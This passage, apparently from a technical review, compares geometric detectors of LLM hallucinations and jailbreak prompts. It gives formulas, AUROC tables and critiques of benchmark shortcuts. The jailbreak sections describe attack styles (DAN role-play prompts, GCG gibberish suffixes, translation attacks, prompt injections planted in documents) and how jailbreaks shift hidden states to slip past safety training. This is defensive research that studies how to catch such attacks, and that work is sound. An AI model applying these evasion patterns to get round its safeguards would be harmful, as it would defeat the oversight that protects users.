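On four of the six sets, density alone did worse than the probability of the whole answer. Adding that probability to the regression helped a lot on MMLU and somewhat on TruthfulQA, but on CoQA and SciQ the combination still did worse than the probability alone.

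Vazhentsev and colleagues also split long answers from Mistral-7B into separate claims and tried to detect the false ones. Density had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for CCP, a score based on token probabilities. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.750. The probe scored 0.489, which is close to chance, so outperforming it is weak evidence that a method works.

Performance dropped when the training data came from other datasets. On TruthfulQA, the regression with density and probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 of probability alone. It was less affected on MMLU, where it scored 0.681. HUQ, a different way of combining the two scores, was more robust, scoring 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU. Both combinations add 5 to 8% to the running time, whereas methods that sample several answers add 315 to 700%.

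### Distance from true and false examples

A detector can also compare an answer with two groups of answers, one true and one false. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PALE. It prompts a language model to answer each training question truthfully and then to invent a false answer, so nobody has to label the results by hand. The method still needs questions with known answers, because the prompt for the false answer includes the right one.

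PALE summarises each group by its centre and covariance, keeping only the five directions in which the group varies most. The score for an answer with vector $z$ is the difference between two Mahalanobis distances:

$$\delta(z)=\mathrm{MD}_{\text{true}}(z)-\mathrm{MD}_{\text{false}}(z)$$

A high value means that the answer is closer to the false examples. (The published formula has the two terms the other way round, but the explanation and the worked examples in the paper match the order used here.) The AUROCs on the models' own answers were:

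| Model | Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | PALE | 0.732 | 0.802 | 0.579 | 0.853 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.576 | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.785 |
| Llama | EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.718 | 0.464 |
| OPT-6.7B | PALE | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| OPT-6.7B | Perplexity | 0.592 | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.639 |
| OPT-6.7B | EigenScore | 0.549 | 0.477 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
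| Qwen-2.5-7B | PALE | 0.837 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.728 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.652 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | EigenScore | 0.537 | 0.613 | 0.634 | 0.585 |

PALE beat perplexity in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Llama on CoQA, where PALE was not far above chance. PALE also scored lower than P(True) with Llama on TruthfulQA (0.732 versus 0.818).

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the first model LLaMA-3.1-7B, a size Meta did not release in that series, and cite the Llama 2 report for it. Two quite different baselines for this model, EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT, have AUROCs within 0.0002 of each other on three of the four datasets, which suggests a copying error. The main labels come from an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, perplexity's AUROC for Llama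 on TyDi QA fell from 0.785 to 0.531, while PALE's fell only from 0.853 to 0.805. PALE kept its lead on the two datasets that GPT-4o labelled.

### How close the model came to another token

At each step, a language model acts as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to adapt two detectors from image classification. Both compare the last hidden state with the model's output weights, so they need no stored answers.

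Let $z$ be the last hidden state, $w_c$ the weight vector for token $c$, $\ell_c$ that token's score before the softmax, and $\hat c$ the token with the highest score. The first detector, NCI, measures how well $z$ lines up with the weights of the top token:

$$s_{\mathrm{NCI}}=\frac{w_{\hat c}\cdot(z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state in training. That average is hard to compute for a large model, so Liu and colleagues instead use the point where all tokens' scores are as equal as possible. In the Llama model they tested, that point is zero, and NCI is the top token's score divided by the length of the hidden state.

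The second detector, fDBD, estimates how far $z$ would have to move for another token to overtake the top one. It averages this distance over $k$ alternatives:

$$s_{\mathrm{fDBD}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\frac{\ell_{\hat c}-\ell_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert\,\lVert z-\mu\rVert}$$

If the top token is 20 times as probable as an alternative, their scores differ by ln 20, or about 3. If their weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the hidden state is 2 units from the boundary between the two tokens. Dividing that distance by a hidden-state length of 40 gives 0.05. Both detectors average their token scores over the whole answer, and a low average suggests a hallucination.

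The numerator of fDBD is the log ratio of two of the model's probabilities. fDBD is therefore a geometrically rescaled confidence score and has little to do with local embedding density.

Liu and colleagues tested both detectors on problems that models solve by writing out their reasoning. CSQA covers common sense, GSM8K school maths and AQuA algebra. The AUROCs, with fDBD averaged over the whole vocabulary, were:

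| Model and questions | Perplexity | P(True) | Semantic entropy, 3 samples | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.477 | 0.606 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.394 | 0.647 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.591 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
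| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.729 | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-3-32B, CSQA | 0.584 | – | – | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Qwen-3-32B, GSM8K | 0.769 | – | – | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| Qwen-3-32B, AQuA | 0.539 | – | – | 0.603 | 0.654 |

fDBD beat perplexity every time, and NCI did so in eight of nine cases. Some of the leads are small. AQuA has only 254 questions, so an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, and on GSM8K with Llama a method that compares sampled answers scored 0.743, close behind both detectors. Semantic entropy might have done better with more than three samples, although raising the number from three to ten barely helped the other sampling method on AQuA.

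Liu and colleagues did not test the plain difference in scores, without dividing by the two lengths, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from geometry. On CSQA, using only the most likely alternative worked almost as well (0.686) as using the top 1,000 (0.692). They also warn that the advantage can shrink on datasets like TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. Still, each detector adds less than a millisecond per token, so a developer who already uses perplexity could easily try either.

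### How much space an answer takes up

Volume scores describe how the hidden states of a single text spread out. Put the $m$ hidden states at one layer into a matrix $H$, with one row per token. The Gram matrix $G=HH^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair of rows, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ show how much the states extend in each of $m$ perpendicular directions. The hidden score and the matrix entropy are

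$$\mathrm{HS}=\frac1m\log\det G=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i,\qquad \mathrm{ME}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_i\log q_i,\quad q_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

If two tokens have perpendicular hidden states of length 2, both eigenvalues are 4, the hidden score is 1.39, and the matrix entropy is 0.69. If the cosine between the states is 0.9 instead, the eigenvalues are 7.6 and 0.4, the hidden score falls to 0.56, and the entropy falls to 0.20. Doubling the length of both states adds 1.39 to the hidden score but leaves the entropy unchanged.

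The determinant can also be computed one token at a time, multiplying at each step by the squared distance between the new token's hidden state and the nearest combination of the earlier ones. A token whose state is nearly identical to an earlier one therefore sharply lowers the hidden score, so repetitive text should score low whether or not it is true.

EigenScore applies a similar formula to a different set of points. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the contrast: the hidden score measures spread among the tokens of one answer, while EigenScore measures spread among several answers to the same question. *INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore as the log determinant of the covariance matrix of the answers' vectors. In practice, one adds a small constant to the diagonal so that the determinant isn't zero:

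$$\mathrm{EigenScore}=\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)$$

Li and colleagues' implementation in the OpenHalDet benchmark sets $\alpha$ to 0.001 and averages the logarithms instead of adding them. If every sample gives the same answer in similar words, the covariance and the apparent risk are both close to zero. Like semantic entropy, EigenScore therefore cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently. Its results are also uneven, as the tables above show. It beat perplexity in only 5 of the 12 comparisons with PALE.

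Researchers disagree about whether high or low scores signal an error. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) associates hallucinations with a larger volume, while *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats high values of a closely related score as a sign of reliable text. If one of these is right for a given task, a detector built on the other would do worse than guessing.

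### What the volume scores respond to

Yeats and colleagues tested the hidden score and matrix entropy by altering correct answers in controlled ways. They started with 550 questions whose answers are numbers: 400 multiplications of numbers from 40 to 59, 70 dates of historical events, and 80 exercises in counting how often a word appears. Each correct answer repeated the question, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then made five kinds of altered answer:

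- **Incorrect:** they changed the number. The largest errors were 100 to 999 in maths, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting.
- **Underconfident:** they inserted "probably", "maybe" or, at the strongest level, "not".
- **Irrelevant:** they put a different question in the prompt, at the strongest level one from another subject.
- **Incoherent:** they repeated the answer up to four times with different numbers, ending on the correct one.
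- **Incomplete:** they cut the answer off, at the strongest level after 70% of its length.

They fed these texts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded its hidden states. They also computed the attention score, which measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The table shows how well each score separated the strongest alterations from the correct answers. The pooled rows combine 75 maths, 70 history and 80 counting questions.

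| Alteration | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, maths | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, pooled | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant, pooled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incomplete, pooled | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Incoherent, pooled | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
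| "Not" inserted, pooled | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Every figure comes from the layer, out of 32, with the highest AUROC on the same data, so they are all somewhat optimistic. The best layer also differed by subject. For wrong numbers, it was layer 30 or 31 in maths, near the output, but layers 14 to 16 for most of the history and counting results. A developer would have to choose a layer in advance, without knowing what users would ask.

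The hidden score detected irrelevant answers well, but repetition may explain why. A correct answer repeats the question from the prompt word for word, so many of its tokens nearly copy earlier ones. An irrelevant answer repeats a question that did not appear in the prompt, which adds new directions and increases the volume. The pooled result supports this explanation because the best layer was the first, where a hidden state still mostly reflects the token itself.

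Length could explain the results for incoherent and incomplete answers, because the incoherent texts are longer than the correct ones and the incomplete texts are shorter. Matrix entropy can reach higher values in longer texts, and it rose for the incoherent answers and tended to fall for the incomplete ones. The hidden score did the opposite, as expected if each extra token adds less new volume than the one before. In the row for "not", the statement "The answer is not 2438" is false, so the row doesn't test confidence.

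### Why pooling subjects hurts

The hidden score's AUROC was 0.92 in maths but fell to 0.57 when the three subjects were pooled. This was partly because the score did poorly on history and counting, and partly because typical scores differ between subjects. If maths answers all score higher than history answers, a correct maths answer looks riskier than a wrong history answer.

A rough estimate of this effect assumes that the three subjects are equally common and that their scores do not overlap. A random false answer and a random correct one then come from the same subject a third of the time. The detector ranks those pairs correctly at its within-subject rate and gets half of the other pairs right. The hidden score's AUROC averages 0.71 within the three subjects, so its pooled AUROC should be 0.71/3 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.57, which matches the measured figure. The same calculation gives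 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, against measured values of 0.56 and 0.60. Under these assumptions, even a detector that was perfect within every subject would reach only 0.67.

Yeats and colleagues found a remedy, which is to compare each answer with altered copies of itself. They located the number in the answer, made six copies by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and computed the score $f$ for each. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the copies, the normalised score is

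$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This removes what the original and its copies share, including the subject and most of the wording. For the smallest errors, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score, and to 0.96 for matrix entropy.

The set of copies suited these errors unusually well. In the counting exercises, the smallest errors were always off by 1, so one of the six copies was always the correct answer. The method also requires a set of plausible alternatives. Numbers have a natural one, but for most answers, such as "James Coburn", one would need another way to generate alternatives.

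More importantly, the model had not written any of these answers. Llama can probably work out many of the products, and would then give a wrong number a low probability. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so the hidden states may look quite different. Yeats and colleagues did not compare their scores with surprisal (the negative log of a token's probability), which might have caught the same altered numbers without any geometry.

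The attention score performs worse on models' own answers. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B across six question sets. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.637 to 0.743 for Llama-3.2-3B across four sets, and ranks the score last of seven attention-based detectors on all of them.

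### Which false answers should leave a trace?

These results suggest that some kinds of hallucination are easier to detect than others. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, proposes three types:

- The answer ignores a supplied passage and stays close to the wording of the question.
- The answer brings in material foreign to the topic, such as an invented mechanism.
- The answer has the right form and vocabulary but a wrong detail, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

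Marín predicts that geometry can reveal the first two types but not the third. The argument concerns sentence encoders, separate models that turn a text into one vector, not the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. These encoders are trained to give similar vectors to texts that are used in similar ways. "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit the question equally well, so their vectors should be about the same.

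For the first type, Marín divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and passage. A ratio below 1 means the answer is closer to the question than to the passage. The ratio was tested on 10,000 questions from HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request. It averaged an AUROC of 0.805 across five encoders, but plain cosine similarity reached 0.941, so there is little reason here to prefer the ratio as a detector.

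HaluEval may also be too easy. Marín therefore had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, without looking anything up, and paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. The test was whether the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one, so guessing would be right half the time. Across four encoders, the results were:

| False answers written by | Pairs ranked correctly |
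|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for HaluEval | 88–97% |
| Claude, for the same 212 questions | 73–76% |
| The non-expert | 69–78% |

Marín concludes that high scores on HaluEval probably come from traces a model leaves when told to write something false. The middle row is evidence against that explanation, because Claude was also told to write false answers and they were about as hard to detect as the human ones. The high scores seem more likely to come from something specific to HaluEval, such as the form or length of its answers.

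The test's accuracy also varied with the type of question. It ranked 57% of the human pairs correctly in subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as how a programming command works, and 88% in subjects where a false answer tended to borrow an explanation from a neighbouring field. For example, the non-expert said that the gene-editing tool CRISPR corrects protein folding, which introduced vocabulary that a correct answer would not contain. This fits the taxonomy, although the sample is small and all the false answers came from one person.

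Marín tested the third type on the 817 pairs of true and false answers in TruthfulQA. A detector based on the direction from question to answer had an AUROC of 0.535, close to chance. Cosine similarity scored 0.365, meaning that the false answers were usually closer to the question. Reversing that ranking would give 0.635, so cosine similarity still helps separate the two kinds of answer. A logistic regression on the same vectors reached 0.731. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers are longer and more hedged. The regression was not tested on answers matched for style, so it remains open whether the separation has anything to do with truth.

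### Do hallucinations gather in basins?

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, make a similar prediction about hidden states. In their theory, when a prompt gives a model little useful information, its hidden state drifts towards a default state, and later layers move it closer. They call the region around the default state a basin. Questions with one correct answer should produce a single clear basin of false answers. A text can have many correct summaries, so the hidden states for true and false summaries should overlap. Misconceptions should form several basins that look just like correct recall.

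Their detector compares a text's distance to the centre of the correct examples with its distance to the centre of the hallucinated ones. It therefore relies on labels and doesn't test whether false answers drift towards the default state. The AUROCs at the best layer were:

| Model | HaluEval questions | MuSiQue questions | FEVER fact checks | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
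| Gemma-2-2B | 0.727 | 0.912 | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.670 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.669 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.663 | 0.738 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | – | – | – | 0.944 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | – | – | – | 0.939 |

Cherukuri and Varshney write that AUROCs for TruthfulQA and summaries stay around 0.5 for all models, but their own TruthfulQA results range from 0.607 to 0.944. Fact checks were harder than misconceptions for every model tested on both, even though fact checks have one correct answer and so should be easy. In the two largest models, misconceptions were also much easier to detect than HaluEval's false answers, which is the opposite of what was predicted. Those tests used only 1,000 examples, however, and have wide margins of error.

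The perfect scores on MuSiQue are suspicious too. They appear at layer 1 or 3, before the model has done much processing, which suggests that the true and false examples differ in some superficial way.

One of the paper's theorems gives a lower bound on how widely correct answers spread compared with hallucinated ones, and this bound rises with the number of valid answers. The measured ratio falls instead, from between 1.8 and 10 for questions with one answer to between 1.0 and 1.5 for summaries, which can have many. These figures don't confirm the theorem, although the paper presents them as confirmation. They don't disprove it either, because the bound contains an unspecified constant.

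Cherukuri and Varshney also shifted the hidden states of correct answers towards the centre of the hallucinated ones, and the predicted probability of hallucination rose. That probability came from a classifier trained to separate the same two groups, so some rise was to be expected.

Misconceptions can sometimes be detected from a model's hidden states, even if they are hard to detect with a sentence encoder. On the models' own answers to TruthfulQA, PALE scored between 0.732 and 0.837, and fDBD scored 0.678 compared with 0.638 for perplexity. A model may repeat a myth while its hidden states still contain some evidence that the myth is false. If they contain no such evidence, no score computed from them can detect the error. *D-Score* (2026), which proposes another score based on the spread of hidden states, excludes that case by definition, because it counts a claim as hallucinated only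 if the claim is false or uncertain according to the model's internal knowledge.

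## Do jailbreak prompts stand out geometrically?

Hallucinations usually follow ordinary questions, but jailbreak prompts are written to get around a model's safety training, so they may look unusual even before the model responds. Several detectors separate known jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, one with 99.2% accuracy. But the jailbreaks and harmless prompts in these tests usually come from different collections, so a detector can score well just by recognising a collection's style. Most of the tests also measure only whether detectors recognise attacks, not whether they can predict which attacks will work.

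### A space built from harmless prompts

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CURVALID*, describe a filter that checks a prompt before any language model reads it. It has four steps:

1. Turn each word of the prompt into a vector with RoBERTa, and pad all prompts to the same length.
2. Train a small neural network to tell which of four harmless collections a prompt came from. The collections are Orca (instructions), MMLU (exam questions), AlpacaEval (requests to an assistant) and TruthfulQA.
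3. Use the 128 numbers in the network's last hidden layer as the prompt's position, and estimate the local intrinsic dimension (LID) there. Compute a measure of curvature from two earlier layers.
4. Train a second small network to label the prompt harmless or adversarial from these three numbers.

CurvaLID therefore doesn't measure distances between the target model's hidden states, so it gives a prompt the same score whether the target is Llama 2 or GPT-4. This lets the filter work without access to the model it protects, but the score can't reflect anything specific to that model, such as which kinds of request its safety training covered poorly.

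CurvaLID estimates LID with a simpler formula than the one Yin and colleagues used for false answers. If $w$ is the distance to the farthest of the chosen neighbours and $\mu$ is the average distance to the nearer ones, then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}=\frac{\mu}{w-\mu}$$

For points A and B in the earlier example, this gives 1.9 and 15.0, close to the previous estimates of 2.2 and 15.4. Adversarial prompts had an average LID of 19.5, compared with 3.5 for harmless ones. These averages may not be literal counts of dimensions, because the paper's definition multiplies the formula by the number of neighbours but its pseudocode does not. The extra factor would not change how the prompts rank.

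The curvature measure compares the vectors $u$ and $v$ of two consecutive words. With $\theta$ as the angle between them in radians, it is

$$\mathrm{TextCurv}=\frac{\theta}{1/\lVert u\rVert+1/\lVert v\rVert}$$

Two perpendicular vectors of length 2 score 1.57, and doubling both lengths doubles the score. In ordinary geometry, enlarging a curve makes it less sharply curved, so the name fits only loosely. Yung and colleagues chose the formula because they assume longer vectors carry more meaning. Inside the trained network, the average score was 33% to 46% higher for adversarial prompts. In the original word vectors it was about 10% higher, so most of the difference appeared after training on the four harmless collections.

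The main test used 1,200 harmless and 1,319 adversarial prompts. The table shows the results along with those of several variations:

| Version of the test | Harmless prompts accepted | Adversarial prompts caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID and curvature | 98.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| LID only | 98.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| No adversarial training examples, local outlier factor | 95.3% | 84.0% | 90.9% |
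| No adversarial training examples, isolation forest | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Two harmless collections kept out of training | 94.1% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Only harmless prompts of at least average length | 98.1% | 100% | 99.0% |

LID contributed the most to accuracy, since curvature alone reached only about 78%. The third and fourth rows replace the second network with standard outlier detectors. The local outlier factor flags points whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after few splits. These two tests used 1,200 harmless prompts and 700 adversarial ones, so labelling every prompt harmless would have been 63% accurate.

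### Does CurvaLID recognise attacks or datasets?

The adversarial prompts came from four collections, and each has features that have little to do with being a jailbreak. The 349 GCG prompts are harmful requests followed by a string of gibberish, and Yung and colleagues apparently used the same string for all of them. The 350 DAN prompts ask the model to play a character without rules. Another 320 come from SAP, a collection of generated attack prompts. The remaining 300, from MathAttack, are arithmetic word problems altered so that models would get them wrong, so they are not jailbreaks in the sense used here.

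A detector could catch every GCG prompt by learning one string, and most of MathAttack by learning to recognise word problems. The collections have recognisable vocabularies. The researchers listed the words that most often appeared as nearest neighbours of other words, leaving out very common ones. The MathAttack list included "apples", "money" and "sold", and the DAN list included fragments of "ChatGPT" and "DAN".

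The same problem is clearer in the test on other languages. CurvaLID was 99.4% accurate on harmful requests in nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. But the harmless prompts for this test came from the same four English collections as before, so a program that flagged everything not in English would have done about as well.

The way CurvaLID builds its space suggests that unfamiliar text will get a high LID. A network trained to sort prompts into four classes tends to pull each class into a tight cluster, as RoBERTa did with requests to a virtual assistant. A prompt from none of the four collections may lie outside these clusters, at roughly the same distance from all its neighbours, which is enough to produce a high LID, as point B showed. A high score may therefore mean only that a prompt comes from outside the four collections.

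One result counts against this explanation. When the researchers trained CurvaLID with only Orca and MMLU as harmless examples, it accepted 94.1% of prompts from AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. If it had learned only to recognise its training collections, it should have flagged most of these prompts. However, false alarms rose from 1.6% to 5.9%, and the attacks came from the same four collections as in training. The new harmless prompts were also mostly plain English questions and requests. A more informative test would use harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, such as unaltered word problems, everyday questions in Swahili or long instructions for a role-playing game.

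Length is another possible shortcut. Because CurvaLID pads every prompt to the same length, its network can detect where the padding starts. Yung and colleagues tested for this by removing harmless prompts below the median length of 106 characters, and accuracy barely changed. But 106 characters is only about 20 words, while DAN prompts often run to several hundred words. Comparing harmless and adversarial prompts of equal length would have been a better test.

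The comparison with other methods is also inconclusive, because the researchers quoted the published results of seven other defences instead of running them on the same prompts. They did not include a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, or a plain classifier trained on the same 128 numbers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* notes that even simple distances between text embeddings can detect hand-written jailbreaks such as DAN almost perfectly. High accuracy on such prompts is therefore weak evidence for LID in particular.

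### Measuring dimension among the words of a prompt

Yung and colleagues also treated each word of a prompt as a point, with the other words of the same prompt as its neighbours. The average LID ranged from 6.3 to 13.1 across the harmless collections and from 8.4 to 24.5 across the adversarial ones. The highest average, 24.5 for DAN, had a standard deviation of 245, so a few extreme values probably produced it. Most of the nearest neighbours were punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "to". With these removed, the averages fell to 3.9–6.1 for harmless prompts and 4.1–7.3 for adversarial ones, and the two ranges still overlapped.

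Estimating a single intrinsic dimension from all the words of a prompt worked no better. The estimate mostly followed prompt length, with a correlation of 0.92 (0.98 for ranks), probably because a short prompt supplies few points and estimates from few points tend to be too low. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about 500 tokens for a reliable estimate. Any test of this measure on jailbreaks therefore has to control for length, or it may just show that the jailbreaks in the test set are long.

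### Neighbours in the model's own hidden states

Detectors that use the target model's hidden states could in principle find something more specific to that model. At each layer, *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares the hidden state of a prompt's last token with those of about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, finds between 3 and 11 nearest neighbours, and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers. If four of five neighbours are malicious at one layer and two of five at the next, the average over those two layers is 0.6.

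This is effectively a probe that uses neighbours instead of learned weights. It needs labels, and its score depends on what kind of examples surround a prompt, not on how densely they are packed or how many directions they spread over.

Azov and colleagues compared SALLIE with Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), an earlier method. RCS first learns a projection of the hidden states that separates benign from malicious examples, and then contrasts a new prompt's distances to its benign and malicious neighbours at one layer. They also tested several other detectors:

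- **A perplexity filter.**
- **PIShield**, a classifier trained on the last token's hidden state at one layer.
- **HiddenDetect**, which measures how similar the hidden states are to a direction associated with refusal.
- **Two commercial language models** that read the prompt and judged whether it was malicious.

The test covered jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input, often in a web page or document, to override those of the application. Azov and colleagues set the thresholds of most detectors to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on a validation set, while the two judges gave yes-or-no answers. The results on text were:

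| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Injections missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 99% | 67% | 33% |
| PIShield | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| HiddenDetect | 17% | 70% | 2% |
| RCS on Gemma-3 | 31% | 31% | 4% |
| RCS on Phi-3.5 | 17% | 0% | 32% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as judge | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as judge | 7% | 1% | 0% |

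The perplexity filter missed nearly all the jailbreaks, presumably because they were mostly readable prose. SALLIE did much better, but having a language model read the prompt worked even better.

PIShield flagged every harmless text, so its low miss rates don't show that it can tell attacks from harmless text. It still scored 0.75 on text for F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. RCS on Phi-3.5 had a higher F1 than SALLIE, 0.88 against 0.79, even though RCS flagged about a third of the harmless texts and SALLIE flagged one in 200. A developer whose users send mostly harmless prompts would probably prefer SALLIE.

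The false alarms also show that a threshold can work poorly on new data. On text, SALLIE's false-alarm rate was about 5 times the limit with Phi-3.5 and about 60 times the limit with Gemma-3. RCS's rate with Phi-3.5 was about 320 times the limit. The rates were this high even though one source supplied text injections for both training and testing. Most of SALLIE's false alarms with Gemma-3 came from two collections of harmless text, which suggests that a prompt's source influenced its score.

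SALLIE did better than the judges on images. With Phi-3.5, it caught all 646 image attacks but also flagged 11% of harmless images. Different settings gave almost the same detection rate with no false alarms. GPT-4.1-Mini missed 33% of the visual jailbreaks and 23% of the visual injections. But many of the malicious images were pictures of text, while the harmless ones came from tests of visual question answering, so here too the detector may partly have learned to recognise a format. The result also depended heavily on the model. SALLIE missed all 140 injections from one collection with Gemma-3 but caught all of them with Phi-3.5.

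### Following a prompt through the layers

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) looks at how a prompt's neighbours change from layer to layer. It stores 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful requests, but no jailbreaks. To score a new prompt, it works as follows:

1. At each layer, rank all 1,600 stored prompts by how close their last-token hidden states are to that of the new prompt.
2. Record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If they are also the ten nearest overall, the average is 5.5. If ten harmful requests are closer than any of them, it is at least 15.5.
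3. Put the averages for all layers in order, which gives the prompt's trajectory.
4. Flag the prompt if an isolation forest, trained only on the trajectories of harmless prompts, finds the trajectory unusual.

Because the method uses ranks, multiplying all the distances at a layer by ten would not change its result. The result depends on which kind of prompt is nearby.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* explains why tracking a prompt's hidden state across layers should help detect jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually combines a harmful request with wording meant to get it accepted. In the middle layers, around 16 to 20, its hidden state tends to be near those of openly harmful requests. After about layer 22, it moves towards those of harmless prompts, and the model may comply. A detector that reads only one layer could easily miss the jailbreak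 by reading the wrong one. Detection worked better with the deeper half of the layers than with the shallower half, and best with all of them.

The tests covered ten attacks on four models. They included GCG's gibberish strings, requests that another language model had rewritten, and translations into Zulu. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
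| MTK | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as judge | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| HSF, a small neural network trained on hidden states | 0.720 | 0.631 | 0.808 | 0.710 |

MTK ranked first among eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. HSF, the closest of the other seven to an ordinary probe, shows how badly a trained classifier can transfer. On the SAA attack, its AUROC was 0.976 for Vicuna but 0.002 for Llama-3. A score that low means the hidden states separated the attacks from the harmless prompts almost perfectly, but HSF scored the harmless prompts as more likely to be attacks. The comparison includes neither a perplexity filter nor prompt length, so it doesn't show whether MTK found more than those simpler signals would have.

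All the test jailbreaks began as requests from a collection called AdvBench, which also supplied part of the store of harmful requests. This contradicts the paper's claim that leakage is ruled out because the stored prompts and the test prompts came from different datasets. The overlap may have had little effect. When the researchers took the harmful requests from a single collection, the average AUROC was 0.885 with AdvBench and 0.884 with SafeRLHF, though both figures are lower than the main results. The choice of outlier detector also affected performance. On three attacks against Llama-2, the isolation forest averaged 0.938, compared with 0.878 and 0.814 for two alternatives.

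### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

A shopkeeper might ask about common shoplifting methods to watch for them, and a detector that has learned to react to words about crime would flag the question. To test for this error, MTK's developers set each detector to wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then ran it on harmless prompts from OR-Bench that are designed to sound harmful. They repeated the test after adding such prompts, labelled as harmless, to the other detectors' training data.

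| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmful-sounding prompts | Attacks caught, after extra training | False alarms, harmful-sounding prompts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
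| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |

(SmoothLLM makes random changes to a prompt and checks whether the model's response is stable. SaP learns a region of hidden states that it treats as safe.)

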